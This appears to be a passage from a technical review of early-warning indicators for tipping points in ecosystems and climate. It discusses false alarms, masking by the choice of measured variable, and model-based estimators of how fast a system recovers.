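**Noise that changes in strength.** Weaker storms can hide a lake's loss of stability, and stronger storms can give a false sign of it. Halving the restoring rate doubles the variance, but a 30% fall in the strength of the disturbances cancels that increase. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, includes steadily strengthening disturbances among the ways a system can leave a stable state, so rising variance can be a fair warning even when the usual explanation for it is wrong.

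**Measurement noise.** Errors that are independent from one reading to the next and have constant variance weaken the signal, because they add a constant to the measured variance and lower the autocorrelation. If the errors in the fold example have a variance of 0.0005, the measured variance rises by 17% over the first three quarters of the approach instead of doubling, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.06 to 0.17 instead of from 0.37 to 0.61. Errors that grow or shrink over time create trends of their own, moving the two indicators in opposite directions.

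This matters for satellite data, which Le Penru and colleagues describe as the main source for research on ecosystem tipping points. A record of several decades usually lasts longer than any one satellite, so compilers have to merge data from successive sensors. If the newer sensors are more precise, the measured autocorrelation of a stable forest rises, as in the last row of the table. The forest appears to be recovering more slowly even though only the measurements have changed. In a forest that really is losing stability, the same improvement can cancel the rise in variance. Lehnertz advises keeping recording settings constant, which is rarely possible for long satellite records. Analysts can at least check whether an indicator jumps at the dates when sensors changed, and compare the merged trend with the trend within each sensor's own period.

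### Shifts caused by noise alone

Pure noise-induced tipping involves no slowing down, but records that end in such a shift still tend to show rising early-warning indicators. Boettiger and Hastings reported this in 2012 after they simulated a population with two stable states and kept only the runs that had crashed by chance. The ecologist John Drake suggested that this pattern might make such crashes predictable.

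Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied by simulating the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which has only one stable state and so cannot tip into another. They ran it thousands of times and kept the runs that strayed to −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from the centre. Variance and autocorrelation both tended to rise in the 1,500 readings before each excursion. They therefore tend to rise before large excursions in general, whether or not a shift follows.

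Large deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with rare fluctuations, explains why. The average wait for an excursion of size D grows in proportion to exp(D²/σ²), where σ is the noise strength and time is measured in recovery times. The duration of the excursion itself, from the last time the system leaves the centre to its arrival at D, grows only as log(D/σ). Going from D = 2σ to D = 4σ multiplies the wait by about 160,000 but lengthens the excursion by only about 0.7 of a recovery time. Rare excursions are therefore sudden and look as though something were pulling the system outwards. Successive steps go in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and take the system unusually far, which raises the variance.

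The indicators show nothing during the long wait before the excursion, and by the time they rise, it has already begun. An observer taking very frequent readings might see it, but would have at most a few recovery times to act, and most excursions that looked similar at first would turn back. Simulations in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* support this conclusion. They produced no consistent warnings when the noise was strong and constant in strength and the control parameter was held far from its thresholds.

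The 2012 result also implies that a researcher who examines the data before famous collapses will find rising indicators in some cases even if every collapse happened by chance. Boettiger and Hastings call this the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom error of treating evidence as proof of guilt because it would be unlikely if the accused were innocent.

The case for a warning is better when the system is also approaching a bifurcation. For the fold, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's 2023 paper gives the average wait for a noise-induced shift as

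$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{|L|}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{8|L|^{3/2}}{3s^2}\right)$$

With s = 0.1, five times the noise in the fold example, the wait falls from about 45,000 time units at L = −0.1 to about 130 at L = −0.04, so the risk goes from negligible to serious over a small part of the approach to the threshold. In the model fitted to sea surface temperatures, the wait drops below the 50-year window about 20 years before the threshold. The rise in variance becomes detectable only about 60 years before the threshold, so it is useful as a warning for roughly 40 years.

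### Slowing down without an abrupt shift

A system's restoring rate can fall, and its variance rise, without a bifurcation. Take the equation dx/dt = h − 0.1x − x³, in which h is the control parameter. As h rises from −1 to 1, the stable state moves smoothly from about −0.97 to 0.97 without a bifurcation. The restoring rate is 0.1 + 3x², which falls from 2.9 to 0.1 as h approaches zero and then recovers. The variance therefore rises 29-fold before a fairly quick change in x, even though that change is continuous and fully reversible.

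Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* that these signals are not specific to abrupt shifts. Masuda's simulations show how little the trend can help to distinguish abrupt transitions from smooth ones. Tau for the variance averaged 0.79 in a harvesting model whose biomass declined smoothly to zero through a transcritical bifurcation, and 0.68 in a related model that collapsed through a fold. Rising indicators are evidence that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but much weaker evidence that it will collapse. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transitions.

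Wagner and Eisenman (2015), in *False alarms*, studied a climate model in which Arctic sea ice retreats as the planet warms. According to a related conference abstract, *Early Warning Signals for Abrupt Change Raise False Alarm* (2015), the model has no bifurcation and the retreat does not accelerate. The summer ice area nevertheless becomes more autocorrelated as the ice disappears, while its variance falls.

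In a later talk, Eisenman (2018) attributed the slowing down to a change in effective heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm the surface by one degree. It increases as open water replaces ice. A simple energy balance shows how this can separate the two indicators. Let y be the departure of the temperature from its equilibrium, C the heat capacity and B the extra heat that the surface loses per degree of warming:

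$$C\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -B\,y + \text{random heating}$$

The restoring rate is B/C, where B is the stabilising feedback and C is the heat capacity, so a larger heat capacity slows recovery. It also reduces the temperature change caused by the same random heating, and the variance is proportional to 1/(BC). If C triples, recovery takes three times as long and the variance falls to a third. The stabilising feedback has not weakened, so the system is no closer to a threshold.

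### When both indicators rise together

The usual safeguard is to require both variance and autocorrelation to rise, which works well against several of the problems above. Stronger disturbances raise only the variance. Growing measurement errors raise the variance but lower the autocorrelation, and better sensors do the reverse. The rule would also have rejected the sea-ice signal, because the variance there was falling.

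It does not protect against disturbances whose memory is lengthening, which raised the variance sevenfold and the autocorrelation to 0.95 in a system that was as stable as before. Large chance excursions and smooth transitions also raise both indicators. Wagner and Eisenman report in a conference abstract that a mechanism similar to the one in their sea-ice model can raise both, even where no bifurcation is physically attainable. In the energy balance, both indicators would rise if C doubled while B fell to a quarter of its value. The variance would double and the recovery time grow eightfold, but B would still be well above zero.

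Analysts compute variance and autocorrelation from the same readings, so one unusual stretch can raise both. Two tests that each give false alarms 5% of the time would both do so 0.25% of the time if their errors were unrelated. With shared data, the joint rate may be higher.

The rule also discards some true warnings. A population whose disturbances shrink along with it can approach a fold with rising autocorrelation and falling variance. In a system driven by long-memory noise, variance may rise greatly while autocorrelation has almost no room to increase. To decide whether such a disagreement is reassuring, an analyst needs data on the disturbances themselves. For a lake, decades of wind and rainfall records would show whether storms had become stronger or wet spells longer while the indicators were changing.

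## Why the choice of measured variable matters

A lake has many variables besides its clarity, including phosphorus, plant cover, algae, the animals that eat algae, and bream. A storm shifts several of them at once, and they don't all recover together. Near a stable state, the recovery splits into combinations of variables, called eigenvectors, and each combination dies away at its own rate. The leading eigenvalue gives the slowest rate. As the lake approaches a fold, only that rate falls to zero. The other combinations recover about as fast as before, and some may recover faster.

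A single measured variable usually mixes the slowing combination with stable ones. In their 2026 paper, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen reduce this problem to two directions. X is the system's position along the direction that slows down, Y is its position along a stable direction at right angles to the first, and the instrument records

$$Z = \cos(\theta)\,X + \sin(\theta)\,Y$$

where θ is the angle between the measurement and the slowing direction. X follows the noisy fold equation. Y fluctuates around zero with a constant restoring rate β and noise strength u. The two are independent, so their variances add:

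$$\text{Var}(Z) = \cos^2(\theta)\,\frac{s^2}{4\sqrt{|L|}} + \sin^2(\theta)\,\frac{u^2}{2\beta}$$

The autocorrelation of Z is the average of the autocorrelations of X and Y, weighted by how much each contributes to the variance. As L approaches zero, the first term grows without limit while the second stays constant. So unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the variance eventually diverges and the autocorrelation reaches 1, but late enough to be a problem.

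Suppose the slowing part contributes 1 unit of variance at L = −1 and the stable part contributes 9. The stable part has a restoring rate of 2, and readings are 0.5 time units apart, as in the fold example:

| L | Distance covered | Variance, slowing part alone | Variance, mixed | Autocorrelation, slowing part alone | Autocorrelation, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
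| −0.25 | 75% | 2 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| −0.04 | 96% | 5 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| −0.01 | 99% | 10 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use a 50% rise as their illustrative detection threshold. The slowing part alone reaches it when |L| is 0.44. The mixed signal has to rise from 10 to 15, so its slowing part must grow sixfold, which happens only when |L| is 0.028. If L takes 40 years to reach zero, the slowing part alone gives 18 years' warning and the mixed signal gives about one. With the stronger noise of s = 0.1, the average wait for a chance shift at |L| = 0.028 has fallen to roughly 65 time units, or about 22 recovery times, so the system might well tip before anyone has measured the rise.

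A ratio of 1 to 9 isn't extreme. If a system fluctuates equally in ten independent directions, a measurement that combines them at random gets, on average, a tenth of its variance from any one direction and the rest from the other nine.

Masking also distorts estimates of the remaining distance to the transition. An analyst who treats Z as X would infer |L| from the inverse square of the variance. At L = −0.04, the mixed variance has risen from 10 to 14, so the analyst would estimate |L| at 0.51, about half its starting value, when 96% of the distance is already gone. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence that a system is far from a transition.

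### Collapses with no warning in the variable that collapses

Ecologists had found the same problem earlier. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) simulated a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. They raised the predator's death rate in small steps until its population collapsed through a fold bifurcation. Neither the predator nor the adult prey showed a warning signal, even though the model ran for 60,000 time units at each step, long enough to rule out short records as the cause. Only the juvenile prey fluctuated more, because the disturbances that faded more slowly near the fold were almost entirely changes in the juvenile population. Fishery managers often count only the older fish, so they could miss such a signal.

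Even in juveniles, the warning signal appeared only under some kinds of disturbance. It appeared when random changes in the death rate affected juveniles alone or the three groups independently. When the changes affected adults alone, or all three groups identically, as a hard winter might, the signal vanished from every variable and autocorrelation fell. In the latter two cases, the disturbances pushed the system along the other two directions, which were becoming more stable. Measuring the right variable therefore helps only if something disturbs the system along the slowing direction. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's result that the signal always appears eventually depends on noise acting on X.

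Boerlijst and colleagues found such silent approaches in three cases from published models, and left open how common they are elsewhere.

The variable that best describes a system's state may be a poor one to monitor. *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) shows this for models of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the current system that carries heat northward. The simplest model has two variables, the differences in temperature (T) and salinity (S) between the equator and the pole. When T and S are scaled by their effects on density, the circulation's strength is T − S. Before the collapse, the slow fluctuations raise or lower T and S together, so most of the change cancels out in T − S. In one run, the variance of T − S doubled, that of T + S rose much more, and that of 2T − S hardly rose.

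The team then measured the standard deviation of 83 quantities in a global ocean model, both far from the circulation's collapse and close to it. It changed little for most, but at least doubled for temperature and salinity in the deep northern and tropical Atlantic. For the circulation's maximum strength it fell mildly, the largest decrease among the 83. The researchers had expected the deep Atlantic to stand out because they had already located the model's edge state, the unstable state on the boundary between the two alternatives and the many-variable equivalent of the hilltop. The edge state differed from the normal state most distinctively in the deep Atlantic, and near a threshold the largest fluctuations are in its direction. Having this reason in advance matters because a search through 83 series is likely to find a rise by chance.

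### Momentum and rates of change

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also study systems with momentum, which the valley picture leaves out. For small displacements y from the valley floor, their equation is

$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} + \eta\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -c\,y + \text{noise}$$

where η is the damping and c, the steepness of the valley walls, falls to zero at the fold. The variance of the position is s²/(2ηc), which grows without limit. The variance of the velocity is s²/(2η), which doesn't contain c at all. The velocity's autocorrelation can change during the approach, but it settles at e^(−ηΔt) instead of 1. An instrument that records speed will therefore miss the slowing down that one recording position would show.

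Something similar happens in systems without momentum when an analyst studies the differences between successive readings, a common way to remove a trend. In the fold example, the variance of the readings rises tenfold between L = −1 and L = −0.01, but the variance of their differences rises by only 50%.

Damping affects how visible the rise in autocorrelation is. For readings one time unit apart, with c = 2√|L| as in the fold, the equation gives these values for position:

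| L | Weak damping (η = 0.5) | Weak damping, no momentum | Strong damping (η = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| −0.25 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Momentum makes the early rise in autocorrelation much easier to see when damping is weak, but when damping is strong, autocorrelation starts close to 1 and has almost no room to rise. Autocorrelation is higher with momentum than without it only if readings are close together, although Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen write that this is always true. With two time units between readings, the weakly damped value at L = −1 would be −0.53, because the system swings past its resting point and successive readings fall on opposite sides.

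### Oscillations and chaos

The same effect causes autocorrelation to fall before a Hopf bifurcation when readings are about half a cycle apart. For example, if a population is approaching a 12-month cycle and its restoring rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per month, the autocorrelation of monthly counts rises from 0.53 to 0.82. For the same slowing down, the autocorrelation stays at zero in counts taken every three months and falls from −0.05 to −0.74 in counts taken every six months.

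*Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* identifies only two ways a steady state typically gives way to an abrupt shift when one control parameter changes, a fold and the abrupt kind of Hopf bifurcation. Several simple models of the Atlantic circulation have this kind of Hopf bifurcation.

Bury and colleagues compared warning signals in a model population with one generation per time step. Heavier harvesting drove the population to a fold, and faster growth made it alternate between high and low years. Lag-1 autocorrelation rose before the fold and fell before the alternation. In both cases it separated transitions from null series better than variance did, but this comparison assumed that the analyst knew whether to expect a rise or a fall. The height of the largest peak in the power spectrum rises before both transitions. Its AUC was 0.83 for the fold, compared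 with 0.53 for variance, and 0.98 for the alternation. In laboratory data on algae and the tiny animals that eat them, the peak also rose before two Hopf bifurcations, while autocorrelation gave no clear signal at any of the three lags tested.

Many systems change constantly. They can move in cycles or be chaotic, in which case the motion never repeats and tiny differences grow. A chaotic system has no resting point to return to, so the usual theory gives no reason to expect a warning before the chaos changes or ends. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, tested whether warnings appear anyway. They simulated four competing species and varied the strength of competition, which took the system from a steady state through increasingly complex cycles into chaos and out again, producing 16 kinds of transition.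 They added measurement error but no random disturbances to the dynamics, so any warning had to come from the changing motion itself.

Each kind of transition had 25 runs that crossed it and 25 null runs with competition held fixed, and the analysis was repeated under nine combinations of sampling rate and measurement error. An indicator raised an alarm when it left the band it had occupied during a baseline period. Many of the 14 indicators had an AUC of 0.9 or more for about a third of the transitions. Sudden expansions, contractions and collapses of chaos were among the easier transitions to anticipate. The hardest were transitions between intricate cycles, such as when a pattern that repeats every four swings starts to repeat every eight, and the cascade of such doublings that leads to chaos. Measurement error easily hid these.

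The height of the spectral peak again did best, with near-perfect scores for almost every transition. No other indicator worked as consistently across transitions, and many rose before some and fell before others. The choice of species also mattered. Before one contraction of chaos, mean abundance was a poor indicator when measured in the second species but an excellent one in any of the other three.

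These results are encouraging for chaotic systems, but they come from a very large amount of data. Competition typically stayed constant for 1,000 time units at each step, and 200 steps preceded the transition, so even the sparsest sampling gave about 20,000 readings. The dynamics were also undisturbed, so the study does not show how the same indicators would perform in a system that weather repeatedly disturbs.

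### How generic are generic indicators?

Lohmann argues in *Observables for early-warning signals of tipping points* that using variance and autocorrelation in practice takes detailed knowledge of the system, because an arbitrary variable can produce both missed warnings and false alarms. These indicators became popular partly because they seemed to work without a model. In *Predicting tipping points* (2026), Lohmann describes a catch-22. Even if analysts establish that a rise in variance comes from critical slowing down, they can't tell whether a major transition is coming, because slowing down also precedes minor ones. Simulated Greenland ice sheets, for example, can settle into several states, including ones in which only the northern or only the southern part survives. Finding out which state comes next takes a detailed model, which generic indicators were supposed to make unnecessary.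 Lohmann calls this view purposely pessimistic and still accepts the indicators as one of several lines of evidence.

Other researchers are more confident in rising variance and autocorrelation, which the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* calls "universal" signatures of many complex systems. The best reason for confidence comes from Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024), who argue in *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions* that a rise in variance along the direction in which the system's recovery is slowing will very probably raise the variance of any measured variable, unless the measurement is at right angles to that direction. They concede that in a system with many variables, large regions may carry no signal.

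Their own test supports both sides, because the place of measurement mattered a great deal while there was still time to act but hardly at all near the transition. They simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder, a flow that starts to shed eddies at a Hopf bifurcation, and ran a trained classifier separately on the record from each point. Well before the transition, the classifier gave warnings in a tapered region of the wake, but none from the horizontal flow directly behind the cylinder. Closer to the transition, it gave warnings nearly everywhere downstream.

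*Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise* (2023) proposes an alternative to variance and autocorrelation, but finds that these simpler indicators work better when records are short or readings are sparse. They also work better when the measured variable lies along the destabilising direction and the analyst has identified that direction correctly, which is the knowledge Lohmann says these indicators require.

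The amount of knowledge needed to choose a variable differs between systems. In Lake Veluwe, ecologists understand the feedback between plants, mud and light, so water clarity and plant cover are sensible variables to monitor even without a calibrated model. Elsewhere, some of the missing knowledge can come from methods that use many time series at once to estimate the direction in which the system recovers most slowly. Researchers still disagree about which measurements are suitable for the Atlantic circulation.

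## Fitting an explicit model of the approaching threshold

Theory predicts the shape of the rise in variance before a threshold, but Kendall's tau does not measure that shape. An analyst can use the full prediction by writing it as an equation with unknown constants, writing a second equation for a system with no threshold ahead, and testing which explains the record better.

### A fold against a stable system

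Boettiger and Hastings made this comparison in their 2012 study of detection limits. Their stable model is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a fixed valley floor and a fixed restoring rate. In their fold model, the control parameter falls steadily,

$$r_t = r_0 - m\,t$$

so the valley floor sinks in step with √r_t and the restoring rate is 2√r_t. If m is zero, nothing changes over time and the fold model reduces to the stable one.

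Given one reading, each model supplies a bell curve for the next. The likelihood of a record is the product of the heights of those curves at the readings that actually followed. A computer adjusts each model's constants to make its likelihood L as large as possible, and the comparison comes down to one number, the deviance:

$$\delta = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{fold}} - \ln L_{\text{stable}})$$

This calculation needs no sliding window, and it can handle uneven gaps between readings because each bell curve allows for the length of the gap. The Neyman–Pearson lemma offers theoretical support, since it shows that no test between two fully specified hypotheses detects more at a given false-alarm rate than one based on likelihood. That guarantee doesn't fully apply here because the analyst has to estimate the constants first.

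The deviance is never negative, because the fold model can always fit a record at least as well as the stable model. An analyst therefore needs to know how large it gets by chance. Boettiger and Hastings simulated 500 records from each fitted model and refitted both models to all 1,000. They did this for a simulated population in a worsening environment, for the laboratory water fleas and for an Antarctic ice-core record of a glaciation. They also computed the trend in variance for simulated records from the same models.

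| Record | Readings | Deviance | Crashes detected at 5% false alarms: variance / likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance / likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 5.1 | 25% / 61% | 49% / 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 6.0 | 5% / 34% | 81% / 35% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 83.9 | 5.4% / 100% | 93% / 0% |

Likelihood did much better than variance when false alarms had to be rare, but it still missed two thirds of the water-flea crashes. For the simulated population, catching 90% of crashes with likelihood produced false alarms in more than half of the stable records, slightly more than with variance.

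For all three records, the fold would have scored better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common measure that combines goodness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. A deviance above 2 is enough for this when the models differ by one parameter. AIC does not show how much the error rates differ among the three choices, so Boettiger and Hastings advise against relying on it.

All the simulated records came from the two fitted models, so the perfect result for the ice core shows that 121 readings are enough to tell those models apart, not that the glaciation began with a fold. Boettiger and Hastings describe the exercise as a best case.

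### TIPMOC: two curves for the variance

Masuda compares two curves for the variance instead of two models of the system. The method, TIPMOC, takes the variance V at successive levels of the control parameter u and works as follows:

1. Start with the first eight levels and fit the power law that theory predicts before a bifurcation, $V = a\,(u_c - u)^{-\gamma} + V_0$. Here u_c is the threshold, γ sets how steeply the variance climbs towards it, and V₀ is a baseline.
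2. Fit a straight line to the same points.
3. Score both fits with the corrected AIC, a version for small samples.
4. Add the next level and repeat. Raise an alarm when the power law has scored at least 10 points lower (lower is better) at three levels in a row. The fitted u_c at that moment is the forecast.

For n levels and a curve with p constants, the score is

$$\text{AIC}_c = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2p + \frac{2p(p+1)}{n-p-1}$$

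where RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve. The line has two constants and the power law four. With only eight levels, the power law has to reduce the squared error to about 1/23 of the line's to win by 10 points. With 40 levels, a reduction of 31% is enough.

A standard optimiser failed to converge in most cases when fitting the power law. Masuda therefore used the fact that ln(V − V₀) plotted against ln(u_c − u) is a straight line if u_c and V₀ are correct. A search program tries many pairs of u_c and V₀ and keeps the pair that brings the points closest to a line. The slope of that line gives γ.

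The main test was a system with two stable states, the lower of which disappears in a fold bifurcation at u = 3.079. Masuda raised u from 0 in at most 50 levels and took 100 readings at each. In one run, TIPMOC raised the alarm at u = 2.702, 88% of the way to the threshold, and forecast the threshold at 3.185. The error was 3% of the whole range but 28% of the remaining distance. TIPMOC raised the alarm before the threshold in all 100 runs. Its forecasts averaged 3.01 with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is not much less than the 0.38 that remained in that one run.

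Masuda then varied the conditions and the system. In the table, a forecast counts as close if it misses by no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting level to the threshold.

| System | Alarm raised | True threshold | Forecast (mean ± standard deviation) | Close forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two valleys, even levels | 100% | 3.079 | 3.010 ± 0.299 | 70% |
| Two valleys, uneven levels treated as even | 93% | 3.079 | 2.942 ± 0.358 | 59% |
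| The same, with coloured noise | 99% | 3.079 | 3.687 ± 3.859 | 32% |
| Harvested population, fold | 99% | 2.604 | 2.548 ± 0.085 | 91% |
| Harvested population, transcritical | 96% | 1 | 0.997 ± 0.142 | 59% |
| Consumer and resource, Hopf | 100% | 2.6 | 2.379 ± 0.118 | 21% |
| Network of 100 cooperating species | 99% | 0.047 | −0.032 ± 0.195 | 55% |

The alarm survived all of this, but the forecast did not. With coloured noise, its standard deviation was larger than the threshold value itself.

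Early alarms, which give managers the most time to act, also placed the threshold too near. In the two-valley system, alarms before u = 2.4 came with forecasts well below the true value of 3.079. This is probably because such alarms happen when the latest few variances are high by chance, which makes the fitted curve bend sharply upwards and diverge too soon.

TIPMOC raised no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a bifurcation, so the true false-alarm rate in each could still be as high as about 3%. One was the stable system whose growing fluctuations gave a misleading tau of 0.87. That system was an easy test, however, because its variance grows in a straight line, exactly the shape of the competing curve. Both systems also had white noise, so the tests don't show how often coloured noise would cause a false alarm. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, on the grounds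 that experimental evidence of diverging variance is still limited.

### Estimating the restoring rate when the noise is red or changing

TIPMOC still depends on variance, which also rises when the disturbances get stronger. Estimating the restoring rate k from the system's movements is more direct. If the system returns at a speed of ky, where y is its present deviation, then regressing the change between readings on y should give an estimate of k.

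Ordinary regression works only if the disturbances are uncorrelated over time. Red noise that has pushed the system away from equilibrium is usually still pushing it the same way, which hides part of the system's tendency to return. Generalised least squares corrects for this by estimating the correlation between successive regression errors and removing it before fitting the slope. Niklas Boers introduced this estimator for Atlantic records in 2021, and *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (2023) explains that it was meant to avoid false alarms from noise whose autocorrelation changes.

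The correction treats both the system and the noise as moving in discrete steps. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, found that on continuously changing systems its average estimate differs from the true value. They proposed fitting the autocorrelation at several lags instead. Suppose readings are one time unit apart and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.76. A system with a restoring rate of 0.27 and white noise would produce this value, but so would one with a restoring rate of 0.5 and noise that loses its memory at a rate of 2. At lag 3, the first system has an autocorrelation of 0.45 and the second 0.30. With b for the rate at which the noise loses its memory, the method picks the k and b that minimise

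$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{3}\left(\hat\rho_\tau - \frac{b\,e^{-k\tau} - k\,e^{-b\tau}}{b-k}\right)^2$$

where ρ̂_τ is the measured autocorrelation at lag τ. A second version fits the power spectrum, which in continuous time is proportional to 1/[(k² + ω²)(b² + ω²)] at frequency ω. It is less sensitive to how the analyst removes the trend.

Morr and Boers tested both on 5,000 random settings. Each setting produced one record in which k fell as it does before a fold and one in which it stayed constant, while the strength and memory of the noise drifted in both. Each record had 14,000 readings, split into 20 non-overlapping windows. The new estimators distinguished the two kinds of record almost perfectly. Generalised least squares came next, then autocorrelation, then variance. When the analysis covered only the first 60% of the approach, during which k falls by just 37%, every method did worse, but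 the new estimators still did much better than the others. Longer records hardly helped variance and autocorrelation, because measuring them more precisely doesn't remove the effect of drifting noise.

Morr and Boers assume that the slower of the two fitted rates belongs to the system, and these results depend on that assumption. The fit can't show which rate is the system's, because swapping k and b leaves the formula unchanged. The simulations were built to satisfy the assumption, with noise that started out at least as fast as the system. If a lake recovers in days from wet spells that last for months, the method will assign the weather's slower rate to the lake, and longer wet spells would then look like a loss of stability.

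Researchers can check this with separate data on the disturbances. Morr and Boers analysed a climate-model simulation of the Sahara's change from savanna to desert about 6,000 years ago, treating rainfall as the noise that drives vegetation. The vegetation's restoring rate fell before the collapse. They also estimated the memory of the rainfall from the fit to the vegetation data, and this estimate agreed to within a factor of about two with the value from the simulated rainfall itself. Neither value had a clear trend, so a change in rainfall memory probably did not cause the rise in variance.

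### Langevin fits

A Langevin equation splits motion into a deterministic part, the drift, and a random part, the diffusion. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is the simplest case, with a straight line for the drift. *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise* estimates both parts from the change Δx over each interval Δt:

$$\text{drift}(x) \approx \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta x \text{ at } x}{\Delta t}, \qquad \text{diffusion}(x)^2 \approx \frac{\text{mean of } (\Delta x)^2 \text{ at } x}{\Delta t}$$

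The restoring rate is minus the slope of the drift at the stable equilibrium. In one test, a system approached a fold while its noise strength fell from 0.2 to 0.06. Variance could then fall while autocorrelation rose, and an analyst might conclude from these conflicting signals that nothing was wrong. The estimated slope revealed the loss of stability, and the estimated diffusion explained the falling variance.

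The formulas are exact only for very short intervals. With readings every 0.5 time units, a true fall in k from 2 to 0.2 would be estimated as a fall from 1.26 to 0.19. The estimate still falls, but by less, so the trend is harder to distinguish from estimation error.

Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, found this direct estimate unstable on a noisy fishery model and used a Bayesian fit instead. They describe the drift within each window by a cubic polynomial,

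$$h(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^2 + \theta_3 x^3$$

and assume a constant noise strength. A sampling program then draws many combinations of these constants, favouring those that explain the data well and agree with broad prior assumptions. Each combination gives a slope at the window's mean, so the result is a range of plausible slopes instead of a single value. The slope is negative while the system is stable and reaches zero when stability is lost.

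In the fishery model, rising harvests tip a lake from predatory fish to their smaller prey. Heßler and Kamps simulated white, pink and red noise (pink lies between the other two) at three strengths each, with 50 readings a year and 15-year windows. They tested whether a rising line explained each indicator at least 100 times better than a constant. The slope passed in all nine cases, whether or not they removed the seasonal cycle. Autocorrelation passed in two cases with the cycle left in and in all nine without it. Standard deviation passed in one case with the cycle left in and in none without it.

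All of these records were approaching a shift, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Neighbouring windows also shared 96% of their readings, which probably inflates the statistical evidence. With coloured noise, the estimated slopes were biased, although they still rose.

The method needs a lot of data. Windows of 50 to 100 readings were usually enough in this model, but one reading a year was far too few. Short windows are a problem for other estimators too. *WAIVES* (2026) estimates the restoring rate of an Atlantic temperature record from its drift in 60-year windows. The rate fell by an estimated 1.1 per year per century, which was less than the uncertainty of 1.2.

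In *Quantifying local stability and noise levels from time series*, Heßler and Kamps (2025) added a hidden source of red noise to the model and applied it to the blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996. In the grid's frequency record, the estimated noise strength jumped about two minutes before the line failure that officially triggered the blackout, possibly because a tree had touched a line. The estimated stability dropped sharply only later, when generators failed. Estimating only the restoring rate would have missed the jump in noise, and estimating only the variance could not have distinguished that jump from the later loss of stability.

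### When the assumed bifurcation is wrong

The type of bifurcation matters most when a fit is used to estimate a date. Before a fold, k² is proportional to the remaining distance, so if the control parameter changes steadily, k² falls linearly and reaches zero at the fold. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) uses this relationship to date the threshold. Before a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation, k itself falls linearly.

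Suppose that the threshold is 40 years away and an analyst measures k without error for the first 20. If the analyst assumes a fold but the bifurcation is transcritical, a line through the first and last values of k² reaches zero in year 27. If the analyst assumes a transcritical bifurcation but it is a fold, a line through the first and last values of k reaches zero in year 68. With noisy data, either line might look acceptable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed a fold in their 2023 forecast for the Atlantic circulation.

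TIPMOC avoids this choice by estimating γ from the data, but the estimates vary so much between runs that Masuda does not use them to identify the bifurcation. The cubic Langevin fit doesn't require the bifurcation type either, since it measures present stability and makes no forecast. But it assumes that the present value of one variable determines the drift. A system with momentum can pass through the same position on the way out and on the way back, and the two movements cancel in the average. With very frequent readings, the estimated drift then looks flat however stable the system is.

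A comparison can also mislead when neither model is right. Boettiger and Hastings's stable model assumes constant noise. If a stable population is exposed to increasingly strong storms, the fold model may fit better simply because it alone allows the variance to rise. Adding a third model, with constant stability and changing noise, would address this case.

Smooth transitions are harder to exclude. In the earlier example of a smooth transition, dx/dt = h − 0.1x − x³, the variance grows roughly as |h|^(−2/3) as h rises towards zero. It increases about fivefold between h = −1 and h = −0.1, while an exact power law with that exponent would give a 4.6-fold increase. The exponent lies between the values for a fold and a transcritical bifurcation, so TIPMOC would probably raise an alarm and place a threshold near h = 0, where there is none.

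## Recovering stability from many variables and transformed data

Most of the models fitted so far describe a single variable, so they fail when that variable is barely affected by the slowing. An analyst can instead estimate the slow direction from several series or, when only one is available, sometimes rebuild the missing variables from its past values.

### Eigenvalues from several series

The simplest multivariate indicator is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which contains the variances and covariances of all measured variables. This eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* proposes using both the eigenvalue and its share of the total variance as warning signals.

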